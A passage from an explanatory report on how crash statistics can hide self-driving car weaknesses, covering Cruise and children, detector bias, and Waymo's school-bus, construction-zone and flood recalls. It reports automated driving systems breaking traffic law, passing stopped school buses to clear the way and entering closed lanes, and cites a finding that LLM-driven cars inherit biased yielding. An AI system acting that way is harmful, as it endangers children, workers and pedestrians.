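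The 74% figure means about three collisions per million miles, where ride-hail drivers would have had twelve. The announcement presents its percentages as a more precise version of those for the first million miles. If they cover that distance, the 95% confidence interval for the 74% reduction runs from 25% to 95%. Cruise's cars therefore probably had fewer such collisions than the ride-hail drivers, by Cruise's own definitions, although the later IIHS count suggests a much worse record. The City and County of San Francisco (2023) had told NHTSA in August that there were too few driverless miles for statistically significant conclusions about crash rates, which was certainly true for severe injuries and deaths.

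The 36 collisions and 66 human crashes could not show how Cruise's cars behaved around children. Cruise had other evidence about that in internal documents, which The Intercept reported on November 6. Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors' Cruise defends itself from recent allegations* quotes The Intercept's finding that the cars had so much trouble recognising children in certain scenarios "that they risked hitting them".

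According to The Intercept, Cruise said in one internal safety assessment that its cars might not take extra care around children, and that they needed to be able to tell children from adults to do so. Cruise staff worried that a car might drive too fast near a crosswalk or near a child who could suddenly run into the road. The company also had little data on children who fell over, rode bicycles, wore costumes or broke away from the adult they were with.

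Its tests also raised concerns. After one set of simulations, staff could not rule out that a driverless car would have hit a small child. In a test drive, a car detected a dummy the size of a toddler but still struck it with a side mirror at 28 mph. The car may have misclassified the dummy, or classified it correctly and planned to pass too close. A real child would have been hurt in either case, but only a misclassification would be a perceptual failure.

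Cruise replied that its software had detected children but failed to classify them as children. The distinction matters because a car that detects a child can still brake. But the reply doesn't address the concern in Cruise's own assessment, which was about the extra caution a car takes only when it classifies someone as a child. As in the earlier ten-metre example, braking only once the child steps out may be too late.

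The company also said that its cars had never collided with a child on the road. It estimated that a potential collision with a child could happen once every 300 million miles, and said it had since reduced the risk. Cruise had driven up to 5 million driverless miles by late October 2023, according to GM Authority's *Cruise traveled 2 million driverless miles in California in 2023* (2024). At the estimated rate, Cruise had a 98% chance of driving 5 million miles without hitting a child. If the true rate had been 20 times as high, or one collision every 15 million miles, the chance would still have been 72%.

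By the rule of three, the clean record showed only that Cruise's cars hit children less often than once every 1.7 million miles. That limit is 180 times Cruise's estimate and about 300 times the national rate at which drivers injure child pedestrians. Cruise would have had to drive 900 million miles without hitting a child to confirm its estimate.

The estimate of one collision per 300 million miles can't have come from counting collisions, because there were none. Cruise must have calculated it by combining separate estimates, as in the harm formula. According to internal documents reported by The Intercept, encounters with children were too few to give much basis for estimating the risk. An estimate like this could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

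If the estimate was about right, Cruise's cars may have been no worse around children than human drivers. At one collision per 300 million miles, all the driving in the United States would produce about 11,000 collisions with children a year. That is more than the estimated 6,615 child pedestrians human drivers injure each year, but human drivers also hit some children without injuring them, and they do most of their driving where fewer people walk than in San Francisco. The documents show that Cruise knew of a specific weakness that its collision record was far too short to measure, but they don't prove that its cars were more dangerous to children than human drivers.

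The Intercept also reported that Cruise had begun running fewer driverless cars during the day so that they would meet fewer children. Cruise didn't give this reason when it announced the cut in August 2023. The measure made some sense, because 51% of child pedestrian deaths happen in daylight, compared with 20% of pedestrian deaths at all ages, according to NHTSA. Running fewer cars during the day reduces the number of encounters with children, but not the chance of an error in each one.

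The cut also made the crash record less useful as evidence about children. A million miles driven late at night count the same as a million miles driven past schools in the afternoon, but they include far fewer encounters with children. A fleet that avoids a hazard will have no crashes involving it, whether or not the software can handle it.

404 Media's *Feds have no idea how many times Cruise driverless cars hit pedestrians* describes a video, part of NHTSA's inquiry, in which a Cruise car accelerates into a crosswalk while two women and two children are slowly crossing. The person who posted the video said the car had illegally gone through a stop sign. The car did not yield to the women either, so poor planning could explain the incident as well as a failure to recognise the children could.

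Cruise never had to show how its cars would perform around children over a longer distance. It had already grounded its fleet after the dragging crash, and its chief executive and nearly a dozen other executives were gone by the end of the year (Michigan Public, 2023).

### Many rare hazards at once

Cruise's trouble with children was a specific weakness that engineers could name and test, as was the difficulty detecting large holes in the road that the same documents described. But Koopman has argued that a self-driving car's remaining risk may come mostly from a very large number of different hazards, each so rare that nobody has seen it yet. Statisticians call this a heavy tail, because the many unlikely events at the far end of the distribution add up to a large share of the total.

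Two fleets with the same death rate can differ in how much each fix reduces their risk. In a hypothetical example, both fleets kill one person per 100 million miles. One has a single defect that causes all its deaths, while the other has 1,000 defects, each of which kills one person per 100 billion miles. After the first death in each fleet, engineers completely fix the defect that caused it. The first fleet then has no more deaths, but the second fleet's risk falls by only 0.1%. Even after 100 deaths, 100 successful fixes and more than 10 billion miles, the second fleet's risk would be only about 10% lower.

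Over the first 100 million miles, the two fleets would have the same crash rate, and both teams of engineers would have fixed every fatal defect they had found. The crash rate would not show which fleet will improve quickly and which will keep having deaths of kinds nobody has seen before.

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind, by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If a company has recorded 50 dangerous errors, and 30 of them were each the only one of their kind, the estimated chance that its next error will be of a new kind is 60%. If most errors are repeats, the tail is probably light. The method works with near misses and simulated failures as well as crashes, so a company needn't wait for deaths to use it. But the result depends on how someone sorts the errors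 into kinds, and broad categories will make the tail look lighter than it is.

The heavy-tail argument is weaker as an objection to crash rates in general, because Waymo's low injury rate already reflects the rare hazards its cars have met. The argument is strongest for deaths, where there are too few to measure even the overall rate, and for new roads and cities, where the cars may meet different rare hazards.

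A car that brakes for any solid object can cope with many hazards that nobody has thought of, so an engineer doesn't have to fix 1,000 hazards one at a time. Human drivers also meet situations they have never seen, and usually manage by slowing down. How heavy the tail of rare hazards is for a particular system depends on how much of this general caution is built into its software.

### Miles from different versions of the software

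The rule of three assumes a constant rate, but software updates can change it, so strictly speaking, a clean record applies only to the version that produced it. Waymo's 271.3 million miles span several years and many releases. The federal report on the Tempe crash lists the car's system as fifth generation, version 10.

In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 3.5 million miles a week in its four largest markets. A new release running on all those cars would cover about 7 million miles in two weeks. If nobody died in that time, the upper limit on its death rate would be about 43 per 100 million miles, or 36 times the national rate.

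Pooling can also hide a recent change for the worse. Suppose the new release doubled the rate of injury crashes. Over 7 million miles, its cars would have about nine instead of five, and the rate over all of Waymo's miles would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million. Tracking the new release separately might reveal the increase, although nine crashes instead of the expected five could still be chance. A release could also lower the overall rate while making a rare danger much worse. If injury crashes fell from 0.67 to 0.60 per million miles but the cars killed child pedestrians at ten times the national rate, those deaths would add only about 0.0005 per million miles, and the total would still look like a clear improvement.

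Waymo replies that pooling is normal in vehicle-safety research. When the IIHS and PARTS, a research consortium, study automatic emergency braking, they often combine cars from several manufacturers to measure the technology's overall effect. Splitting the data into smaller groups makes each result less certain. Waymo adds that recent miles carry more weight because the fleet has grown quickly, and the first half of 2026 did account for about 35% of the miles in its four largest markets.

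This is a good defence of the 82% figure as a measure of what Waymo's cars have done so far. Combining versions may understate how safe the current one is if the older ones were worse. Old miles are also useful evidence about a new release if the update didn't change most of the car's behaviour. But a study that finds emergency braking effective across several carmakers doesn't show that each carmaker's system works, and nobody would use the study to approve a new system.

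Waymo accepts this distinction. It relies on its safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough, then uses the crash record to check whether that process worked. This check comes fairly quickly for common injuries, but for a harm as rare as a child's death, it would come only after the release had been replaced many times.

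## Averages that hide bad conditions and unequal risks

A weakness can cause plenty of crashes and still not show in the overall rate if they all happen on a small share of the miles. Suppose a fleet crashes at one tenth of the human rate on 98% of its miles and at five times the human rate on the other 2%, which it drives in heavy rain. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that human drivers crash equally often in heavy rain and in other weather. The fleet's crash rate, as a fraction of the human rate, is:

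$$0.98 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 5 = 0.198$$

The fleet has 80% fewer crashes than human drivers, about the same as Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes, but in heavy rain it is five times as dangerous as they are. If human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which is Waymo's benchmark, the fleet would have about 75 in 100 million miles. About 38 of those would happen in heavy rain, where human drivers would have had seven or eight. Keeping the cars off the road in heavy rain would halve the total, but the 80% figure doesn't show this.

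### The miles nobody records

To expose the problem, analysts need separate crash counts and mileage in heavy rain for both the fleet and human drivers. After only 10 million miles, the fleet would have had about four injury crashes in heavy rain, compared with 0.75 for human drivers. A fleet that matched human drivers would have four or more by chance less than 1% of the time. But if analysts split that fleet's miles into 50 conditions of this size, there would be a 31% chance that at least one looked this bad through luck. Analysts can reduce this risk by choosing the conditions in advance or by checking a suspicious one against later miles.

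Human mileage in particular light and weather conditions is usually missing. Police reports record the conditions at a crash, but nobody records them for trips that end safely. A robotaxi company knows when and where its cars drove, while official traffic estimates for everyone else are annual averages.

*Do time of day and day of week matter*, a Waymo study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, fills part of this gap. It used detailed traffic volumes from the data company Inrix to estimate human crash rates by time of day. Those rates peaked between midnight and 4 a.m., at two to six times the average. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer injury crashes than human drivers at every time of the week examined. The cars also drove more at dangerous hours and in dangerous places than people do. Human drivers with the same pattern would have crashed 1.4 to 1.7 times as often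 as the average driver, and Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than those drivers would have had.

That is good evidence against a general weakness at night. It is weaker evidence about the effects of light and weather, because a period of several hours can mix daylight, dusk and darkness, and the study didn't separate wet hours from dry ones.

Even without a breakdown, the average limits how bad a hidden condition can be. If *w* is the share of human crashes that happen in condition *i*, and *r* is the fleet's crash rate there divided by the human rate, the overall ratio *R* is:

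$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_i \le \frac{R}{w_i}$$

Waymo's 82% reduction gives an *R* of 0.18. Its cars could therefore crash at up to nine times the human rate in a condition that accounts for 2% of human crashes. They would reach that limit only if they never crashed in any other condition. The limit assumes that the fleet and human drivers meet each condition equally often. It is fairly tight for common conditions but too loose to be useful for very rare ones.

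### Automatic braking in the dark

The best-measured example of an uneven benefit is pedestrian automatic emergency braking, a feature of ordinary cars that warns the driver and applies the brakes if the car is about to hit someone on foot. It isn't an ADS, because a person does the driving, but carmakers have sold the same models with and without it, which allows an unusually clean comparison.

Cicchino (2022) studied nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes of cars from model years 2017 to 2020 in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*. Cars with the braking system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, and 30% fewer that injured someone. About 650 of the crash reports had enough detail to compare conditions, and the results are in IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022).

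| Condition | Odds of a pedestrian crash with the system |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% lower |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial lighting | 33% lower |
| Night, without street lighting | No difference |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% lower |
| Speed limit of 30 to 35 mph | 34% lower |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | No reduction |
| Car turning | No reduction |

One of Cicchino's two methods compares pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system can't affect, so she didn't need to know how far anyone drove on unlit roads. Suppose cars without the system have 30 pedestrian crashes on unlit roads for every 100 crashes of the other type there. If cars with the system also have 30 per 100, the system isn't helping on those roads, however many miles each group drove. Jang's comparison of rear-end crashes uses the same idea.

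Cicchino found no evidence that the system works on unlit roads, but that result comes from only part of the 650 crashes, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The result also doesn't suggest that the system makes the dark more dangerous, whereas rain was more dangerous for the invented fleet. But three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, so the system may well prevent a smaller share of deaths than of crashes.

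Track tests support the finding. IIHS drove eight small SUVs towards pedestrian dummies in full darkness. Most cars that would have earned its top rating in daylight fell one grade with high beams and two with low beams. The only car that used radar alone did as well in the dark as in daylight, but its daylight performance was the worst of the eight. The two best cars combined a camera with radar. Three others with the same combination did no better than the two with only cameras, so having a sensor that works in the dark wasn't enough by itself.

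### Reflective clothing

People who walk or work on dark roads often wear reflective clothing so that drivers notice them. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports tests of three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car drove at 25 mph toward an adult dummy crossing its path, with repeated runs across 13 combinations of clothing, headlights and road lighting. The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru hit it only once.

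The table gives the average reduction in speed for the Honda and the Mazda with low beams. A reduction of 0% means the car didn't brake. The highest lighting level, 20 lux, is the federal recommendation for crosswalks.

| Car | Road lighting | Black clothing | White clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on limbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
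| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

Strips on the arms and legs help human drivers recognise a moving person, but neither the Honda nor the Mazda ever slowed for a dummy wearing them. The strips resembled those on road workers' outfits, although the clothing under them was black instead of bright orange or yellow. IIHS doesn't know why the systems failed. The tests measured only braking, so they can't show whether a car missed the dummy or detected it and labelled it as something else.

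Crash data would probably not reveal this weakness, because nobody knows how many miles people drive past pedestrians in reflective clothing. IIHS's ordinary night test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, didn't reveal it either, and the CR-V had earned the second-highest rating in that test.

Newer systems are better, but the improvement is uneven. A 2019 Forester did no better than several rivals in the earlier night tests, whereas the 2023 model stopped almost every time. IIHS's *2025 Honda CR-V* rates the newer Honda "acceptable" for pedestrian braking, the second-highest of four grades, but the rating doesn't show whether the car now brakes for pedestrians wearing reflective strips. According to Streetsblog USA (2025), the motoring organisation AAA found that the most recent systems still failed to detect an adult dummy about 40% of the time after dark, at around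 25 mph in otherwise ideal conditions.

These failures don't carry over directly to robotaxis. Waymo's cars have lidar, which supplies its own light, and their injury-crash rate in the middle of the night is well below that of human drivers. But a car that handles darkness well may still have trouble with reflective material.

### Dawn, dusk and turns

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) appears to have found a similar weakness in self-driving cars. It concluded that they crash 5.25 times as often as human-driven cars at dawn or dusk, and about twice as often when turning. If those were crash rates, the cars would be a real counterpart to the fleet that fails in the rain.

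Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each of 548 self-driving car crashes in California with five crashes of human-driven cars that happened at the same or a similar place, on the same type of road, and at a similar time and day of the week. They then used a statistical model to estimate an odds ratio for each feature of the crashes, with a ratio above 1 meaning that the feature was more common in the self-driving crashes. The ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 10.8) and 1.99 for turns (1.4 to 2.8). Many other ratios were below 1, including 0.34 for rain.

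An ordinary study of this kind compares people who have a disease with people who don't. Here, both groups had crashed, so the ratios describe how the crashes differ, not how likely a crash is. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 100 crashes, five of them at dusk, and self-driving cars have 20, four of them at dusk. The self-driving cars crash less at dusk, yet their odds ratio for dusk is 4.75, because the odds that a crash happened at dusk are 4 to 16 for them and 5 to 95 for human drivers.

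Calculating risk would require knowing how many miles each group drove at dusk. In their supplement, Abdel-Aty and Ding write that a direct comparison is "still not viable" because the amounts of driving are so unequal. The supplement's raw figures also don't show the pattern. Only 2.6% of the 548 self-driving crashes, or about 14, happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of the human crashes. Turns accounted for 10.8% of the self-driving crashes and 10.5% of the human ones.

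The high ratios therefore appear only after matching and statistical adjustment. The researchers matched crashes by time of day, so most crashes in a set probably happened in the same light, and the dusk result must depend on the few sets where the light differed. The model also adjusts for injury severity. Because injuries are a result of a crash, this adjustment can distort comparisons of its causes.

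Waymo's record makes a fivefold risk at dawn or dusk hard to believe, at least for its current cars. If 4.9% of human crashes happen at dawn or dusk, 5.25 times as many would be about 26% of the human total. Waymo's injury crashes at all hours are only 18% of that total. This comparison assumes that Waymo drives about as much at dawn and dusk as human drivers do, and that injury crashes follow the same pattern as crashes in general. The 548 crashes involved older cars, which may have been worse.

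Abdel-Aty and Ding's result for turns is also doubtful. In Jang's comparison, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. This doesn't refute Abdel-Aty and Ding, who counted every kind of turn, but Waymo's low crash rate at intersections is another reason to doubt their result.

Jang also shows how breaking down crashes by type can suggest a weakness that doesn't exist. Reversing crashes at first seemed to make up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. The definition of "serious" included any crash after which a vehicle was towed, and robotaxi companies often tow their own cars for reasons other than damage. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes qualified as serious.

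Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that shadows and reflections at dawn and dusk confuse the sensors. That is plausible, but crash reports don't show what a car detected. Luis Ignacio Hojas, a lecturer at the Polytechnic University of Madrid, similarly says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024) that the statistical approach obscures specific technical problems, and that finding them would take more detailed accident studies.

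### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Averaging over people can hide as much as averaging over miles. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that the detectors of the time were clearly worse at detecting children. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern's *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) found that detectors were worse at detecting people with darker skin in BDD100K, a large collection of American driving images. Neither the time of day nor objects blocking the view explained the difference.

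*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test of eight detectors on 8,311 images from cameras on cars. Four were general-purpose detectors, such as YOLOX and Faster R-CNN, and four were designed to detect pedestrians. In the revised version of the paper, the detectors missed 44% of children and 24% of adults on average. At night they missed 63% of children and 38% of adults, although the night figure for children is based on only about 70 children.

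A detector that performs well on average can still miss many children. Faster R-CNN was among the best detectors overall and missed only 5% of adults, but it missed 26% of children. This gap of 21 percentage points was slightly larger than the average gap for all eight detectors. The detectors missed children significantly more often than adults in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection.

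The evidence on skin tone is much weaker. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Greater risk of being hit* reported from the first version of the study that detection was 7.5% more accurate for people with lighter skin, and King's College London warned that minorities might face severe injury. In the revised version, the detectors missed slightly more people with lighter skin (30.2%) than with darker skin (29.7%), and the average gap of 0.44 percentage points could easily be chance. The three detectors that showed a significant difference all missed lighter-skinned people more often. Li and colleagues used BDD100K for this comparison, as Wilson and colleagues had, so the earlier gap may have depended on the detectors or on how the researchers scored them.

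Later work looks at differences that matter within every group. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight camera detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors were worse at detecting people standing with their legs together and people seen from the side, which is how someone crossing the road usually appears to a driver. Parked cars often hide pedestrians' legs, and hidden legs caused more misses than a hidden head or upper body. Even for the best detector, Cascade R-CNN, the miss rate at a medium confidence setting was 9.6 points higher when the right knee was hidden and 5.2 points higher when a wrist was hidden.

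In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) trained seven detectors to distinguish nine kinds of pedestrian, including wheelchair users and people with walkers or canes. The best average precision, the standard detector score explained earlier, was 72% for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 44% for pedestrians without aids and only 14% for cane users. The score for cane users was low largely because the detectors often labelled them as pedestrians without aids. A car that made this mistake would still detect a person, but might not allow for a slower crossing. The cameras stood on poles in a car park and graduate students acted as the pedestrians, so the scores may not hold for a moving car and real users of mobility aids.

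Equal detection wouldn't guarantee equal treatment either. Human drivers show racial and gender bias in whom they yield to. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests whether language models and vision-language models make similarly biased decisions, and its title indicates that they can. Such bias would be a planning error, which no test of the detector could reveal.

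### Whether robotaxis share the gaps, and whether anyone is hurt

All of these detector tests used single camera images, while Waymo's cars combine cameras with lidar and radar and track people over time. Lidar should reduce any gap that comes from poor light. It helps less with a gap that comes from size, because a small child reflects fewer pulses than an adult at the same distance. Cruise's cars also had lidar, yet its staff still worried about how well the cars recognised children. In 2023, researchers at King's College London asked manufacturers to be more open about how their commercial detectors perform, but no robotaxi company appears to have published separate miss rates for children and adults.

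A detector can also miss a child in one image without the car hitting the child, because later images give it more chances. If a detector missed 44% of children in each image and its errors were independent, it would miss the same child in ten consecutive images only about 0.03% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, though, since a child who is too small or too dark to detect in one image will probably be hard to detect in the next.

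Size probably explains much of the gap. Li and colleagues found that children and missed pedestrians both tend to take up little of the image. A 1.1-metre child looks as tall in the image as a 1.75-metre adult standing 1.6 times as far away, so a detector that first detects the adult at 60 metres might not detect the child until about 38. With the reaction time and braking used earlier, a car needs 12 metres to stop from 25 mph, so it would stop in time for both. From 50 mph it needs 42 metres, so it would stop in time for the adult but hit the child.

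No study here shows that self-driving cars injure children, darker-skinned people or disabled people at a higher rate than other pedestrians. But Waymo's crash record cannot rule this out, because seven pedestrian injury crashes are too few to compare groups.

A self-driving fleet could reduce injuries more for some groups than for others without leaving any group worse off than with human drivers. For example, it might injure 90% fewer adult pedestrians but only 60% fewer children. Someone who insists that no group be made worse off could accept that fleet, but would have to reject the technology Koopman and Widen imagined, which halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths.

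## Dangerous behaviour that causes no crash

A car that drives past a school bus while children are getting off has done something dangerous, even if it hits nobody because no child happened to step out. Crash rates leave out every error that ends harmlessly by chance.

Violations and near misses are more common than crashes, so they can give an earlier warning. A violation breaks a traffic law, whether or not anyone is nearby, and a near miss is a collision that somebody only just avoids. Suppose that one illegal pass of a school bus in 1,000 injures a child. After 100 illegal passes, a fleet would have a 90% chance of having injured nobody, but a count of the passes would show that its cars kept breaking the rule. The count wouldn't show how dangerous each pass was, though, because it would be the same if only one pass in a million injured a child.

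Since August 2025, Waymo has had trouble of this kind with school buses, closed freeway lanes and flooded roads.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side, is extended. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and down its other side. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car passed near students who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

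FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check the cameras on its own buses. No bus driver had reported a Waymo, but the footage showed Waymos illegally passing stopped buses as far back as the first week of classes in August. By December 1, Waymo had received 20 tickets in Austin, and Atlanta's schools knew of six cases, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

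Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 cars that month. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars try not to hold up priority vehicles, which include buses. A software release dated August 20 changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. The car had recognised the bus and had stopped or begun to stop for it, but a bad prediction led it to put clearing the way ahead of waiting.

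Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before that release, so those miles contained no evidence about the new behaviour. Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new, they undermine safety claims based on miles driven with older software.

The recalled defect doesn't explain every violation. Waymo linked it to 12 tickets, all between September 25 and November 14, but Austin's first violations came before the August release had reached most of the fleet. Some cars also never stopped. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes a video from December 19 in which a Waymo slows but keeps moving as an adult and a child cross in front of it. That car may have failed to recognise the bus's signals, or recognised them and planned badly.

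Waymo finished installing its fix on November 17 and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In early December, the Austin district lent the company seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests. Two or three more violations followed, the district's transport director said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the district had issued 25 tickets by early March, though no Waymo had hit a child at a bus stop there.

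The timing of the tickets suggests that the fix removed the defect Waymo had found but left other causes in place. Austin issued 20 tickets in about 15 weeks up to December 1, then five in the next 12 or so school weeks. If most of the 12 tickets that Waymo linked to the defect came from Austin, about eight of the first 20 had other causes. That is roughly one every two weeks, nearly the same pace as the later tickets.

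### A wrong answer from a remote worker

Human error caused at least one of the later violations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes it. On January 12, 2026, a clear, dry morning in Austin, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

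The software presumably sent the question because it was unsure what it was seeing, so weak recognition may have contributed. But the car had stopped correctly and would have broken no law by staying there. As with Cruise's decision to pull over after a collision, one mistaken input was enough to set the car moving when waiting would have done little harm.

Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

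### The federal query and the tickets that stopped

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a fix has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents" happened after the date of the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

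These statements can both be true. The period after the fix included about three times as many school weeks as the period before it that autumn, and Waymo had more cars on the road, so most incidents could have come later even if the rate had fallen. Most of Austin's tickets came before the fix, so NHTSA must have counted incidents elsewhere or incidents without a ticket. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the agency kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't work out the rate.

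Waymo's reply is good evidence, at least for Austin, where all 519 school buses carry cameras. There were about 20 school weeks between April and early November. At the winter's pace, Waymo would have received about eight tickets in that time, and the chance of receiving none would have been about one in 3,000. The cars there have very probably improved, or at least meet fewer stopped buses. A lack of tickets is weaker evidence where buses have no cameras. Koopman notes that the reports from Atlanta depended on people witnessing the violations.

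### How often human drivers pass school buses

On one day each year, American school bus drivers count the vehicles that pass them illegally. In 2026, 101,334 drivers counted 56,024 illegal passes, according to *School Buses Are Back*, a notice from Washington State's education office (OSPI). About 26% of the country's bus drivers took part. Scaling this count up to all school bus drivers and a 180-day school year gives the 38.4 million illegal passes a year reported by School Bus Fleet (2026). That is about one for every 86,000 miles Americans drive.

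Austin's cameras give a much lower rate. From August to early December 2025, the school district mailed more than 6,700 tickets and recorded 19 Waymo violations, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. If Austin's roughly one million residents each drive about 10,000 miles a year, human drivers received roughly one ticket per 430,000 miles.

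If Waymo's cars drove 4 million miles in Austin over those weeks, they would have had one violation per 210,000 miles. That mileage is plausible, given that they had driven 21.1 million miles there by June 2026. The resulting rate is about twice the human rate according to Austin's cameras, but less than half the human rate according to the national survey. The camera figures are the fairer comparison, because the same cameras recorded both groups. Miles are still a poor measure of exposure to stopped school buses, because human drivers cover many of their miles on freeways, where school buses don't stop, and robotaxis cover many of theirs at night, when few school buses are running.

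Critics have put Waymo much further behind human drivers. Koopman roughly estimated that its record might be ten times worse. A column in School Transportation News put it at 65 times worse, because one in four Waymos had illegally passed a bus, compared with one in 263 ordinary vehicles. But robotaxis drive all day, while ordinary cars are parked for most of it, so a per-vehicle comparison is bound to make Waymo look bad.

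Waymo told The Independent that it was "invested in demonstrating" better performance around school buses than human drivers. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that this is not a claim to have achieved it.

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the Austin district's police, told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Koopman puts the share who reoffend at 2%. That figure is weak evidence that tickets change behaviour. At one ticket per 430,000 miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would get a ticket about once in 43 years, so only about 2% of drivers would get a second within a year even if none of them changed how they drove. Ticketed drivers are probably worse than average and would otherwise reoffend more often than that, so some may have learned from the ticket. The better reason to hold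 Waymo to a higher standard is that it can change the software in every car within days, whereas no authority can change how human drivers behave that quickly.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times in April and May 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars did so in Phoenix, where they failed to recognise ramp closure signs. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo attributed the Bay Area incidents to the cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car had sped up among construction signs and lights and he had expected to die.

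Waymo restricted freeway driving after the May incidents, recalled 3,871 cars in June, and began returning to freeways on June 25. Its new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car if it might already be inside one.

On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo didn't explain in its public statements whether these were errors of recognition or of priority.

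California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. A department spokesman called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo replied that the latest construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions.

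Sixteen incursions without a collision are weak reassurance, because they are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance of up to 17% that each one would cause a collision. Even this limit is too low, because it treats the incursions as independent. Fifteen of the 16 happened on three days, in groups of five, seven and three, presumably because cars with the same software made the same mistake at the same closure. If each of the four days counts as a single trial, the limit rises to about 53%. The true chance is probably far lower than either figure, but we can't conclude that from the lack of collisions.

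Waymo couldn't answer the DMV with its comparison with human drivers either, because that comparison covers only surface streets. It also couldn't use the fall in its crash rate that the Los Angeles Times found, because a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything adds miles but no crash, which slightly lowers the rate.

The DMV also stressed that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action. Waymo had therefore either misunderstood the problem with construction zones that the first incursions revealed, or only partly fixed it. To get the ban lifted, the company must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

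### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the same defect in 3,791 cars: on faster roads, they might slow for such water without stopping. The software had recognised a possible danger, so the error was again one of priority. Stopping in a fast lane has its own risks, which may be why the software didn't stop the car, but driving into deep water can cause a loss of control.

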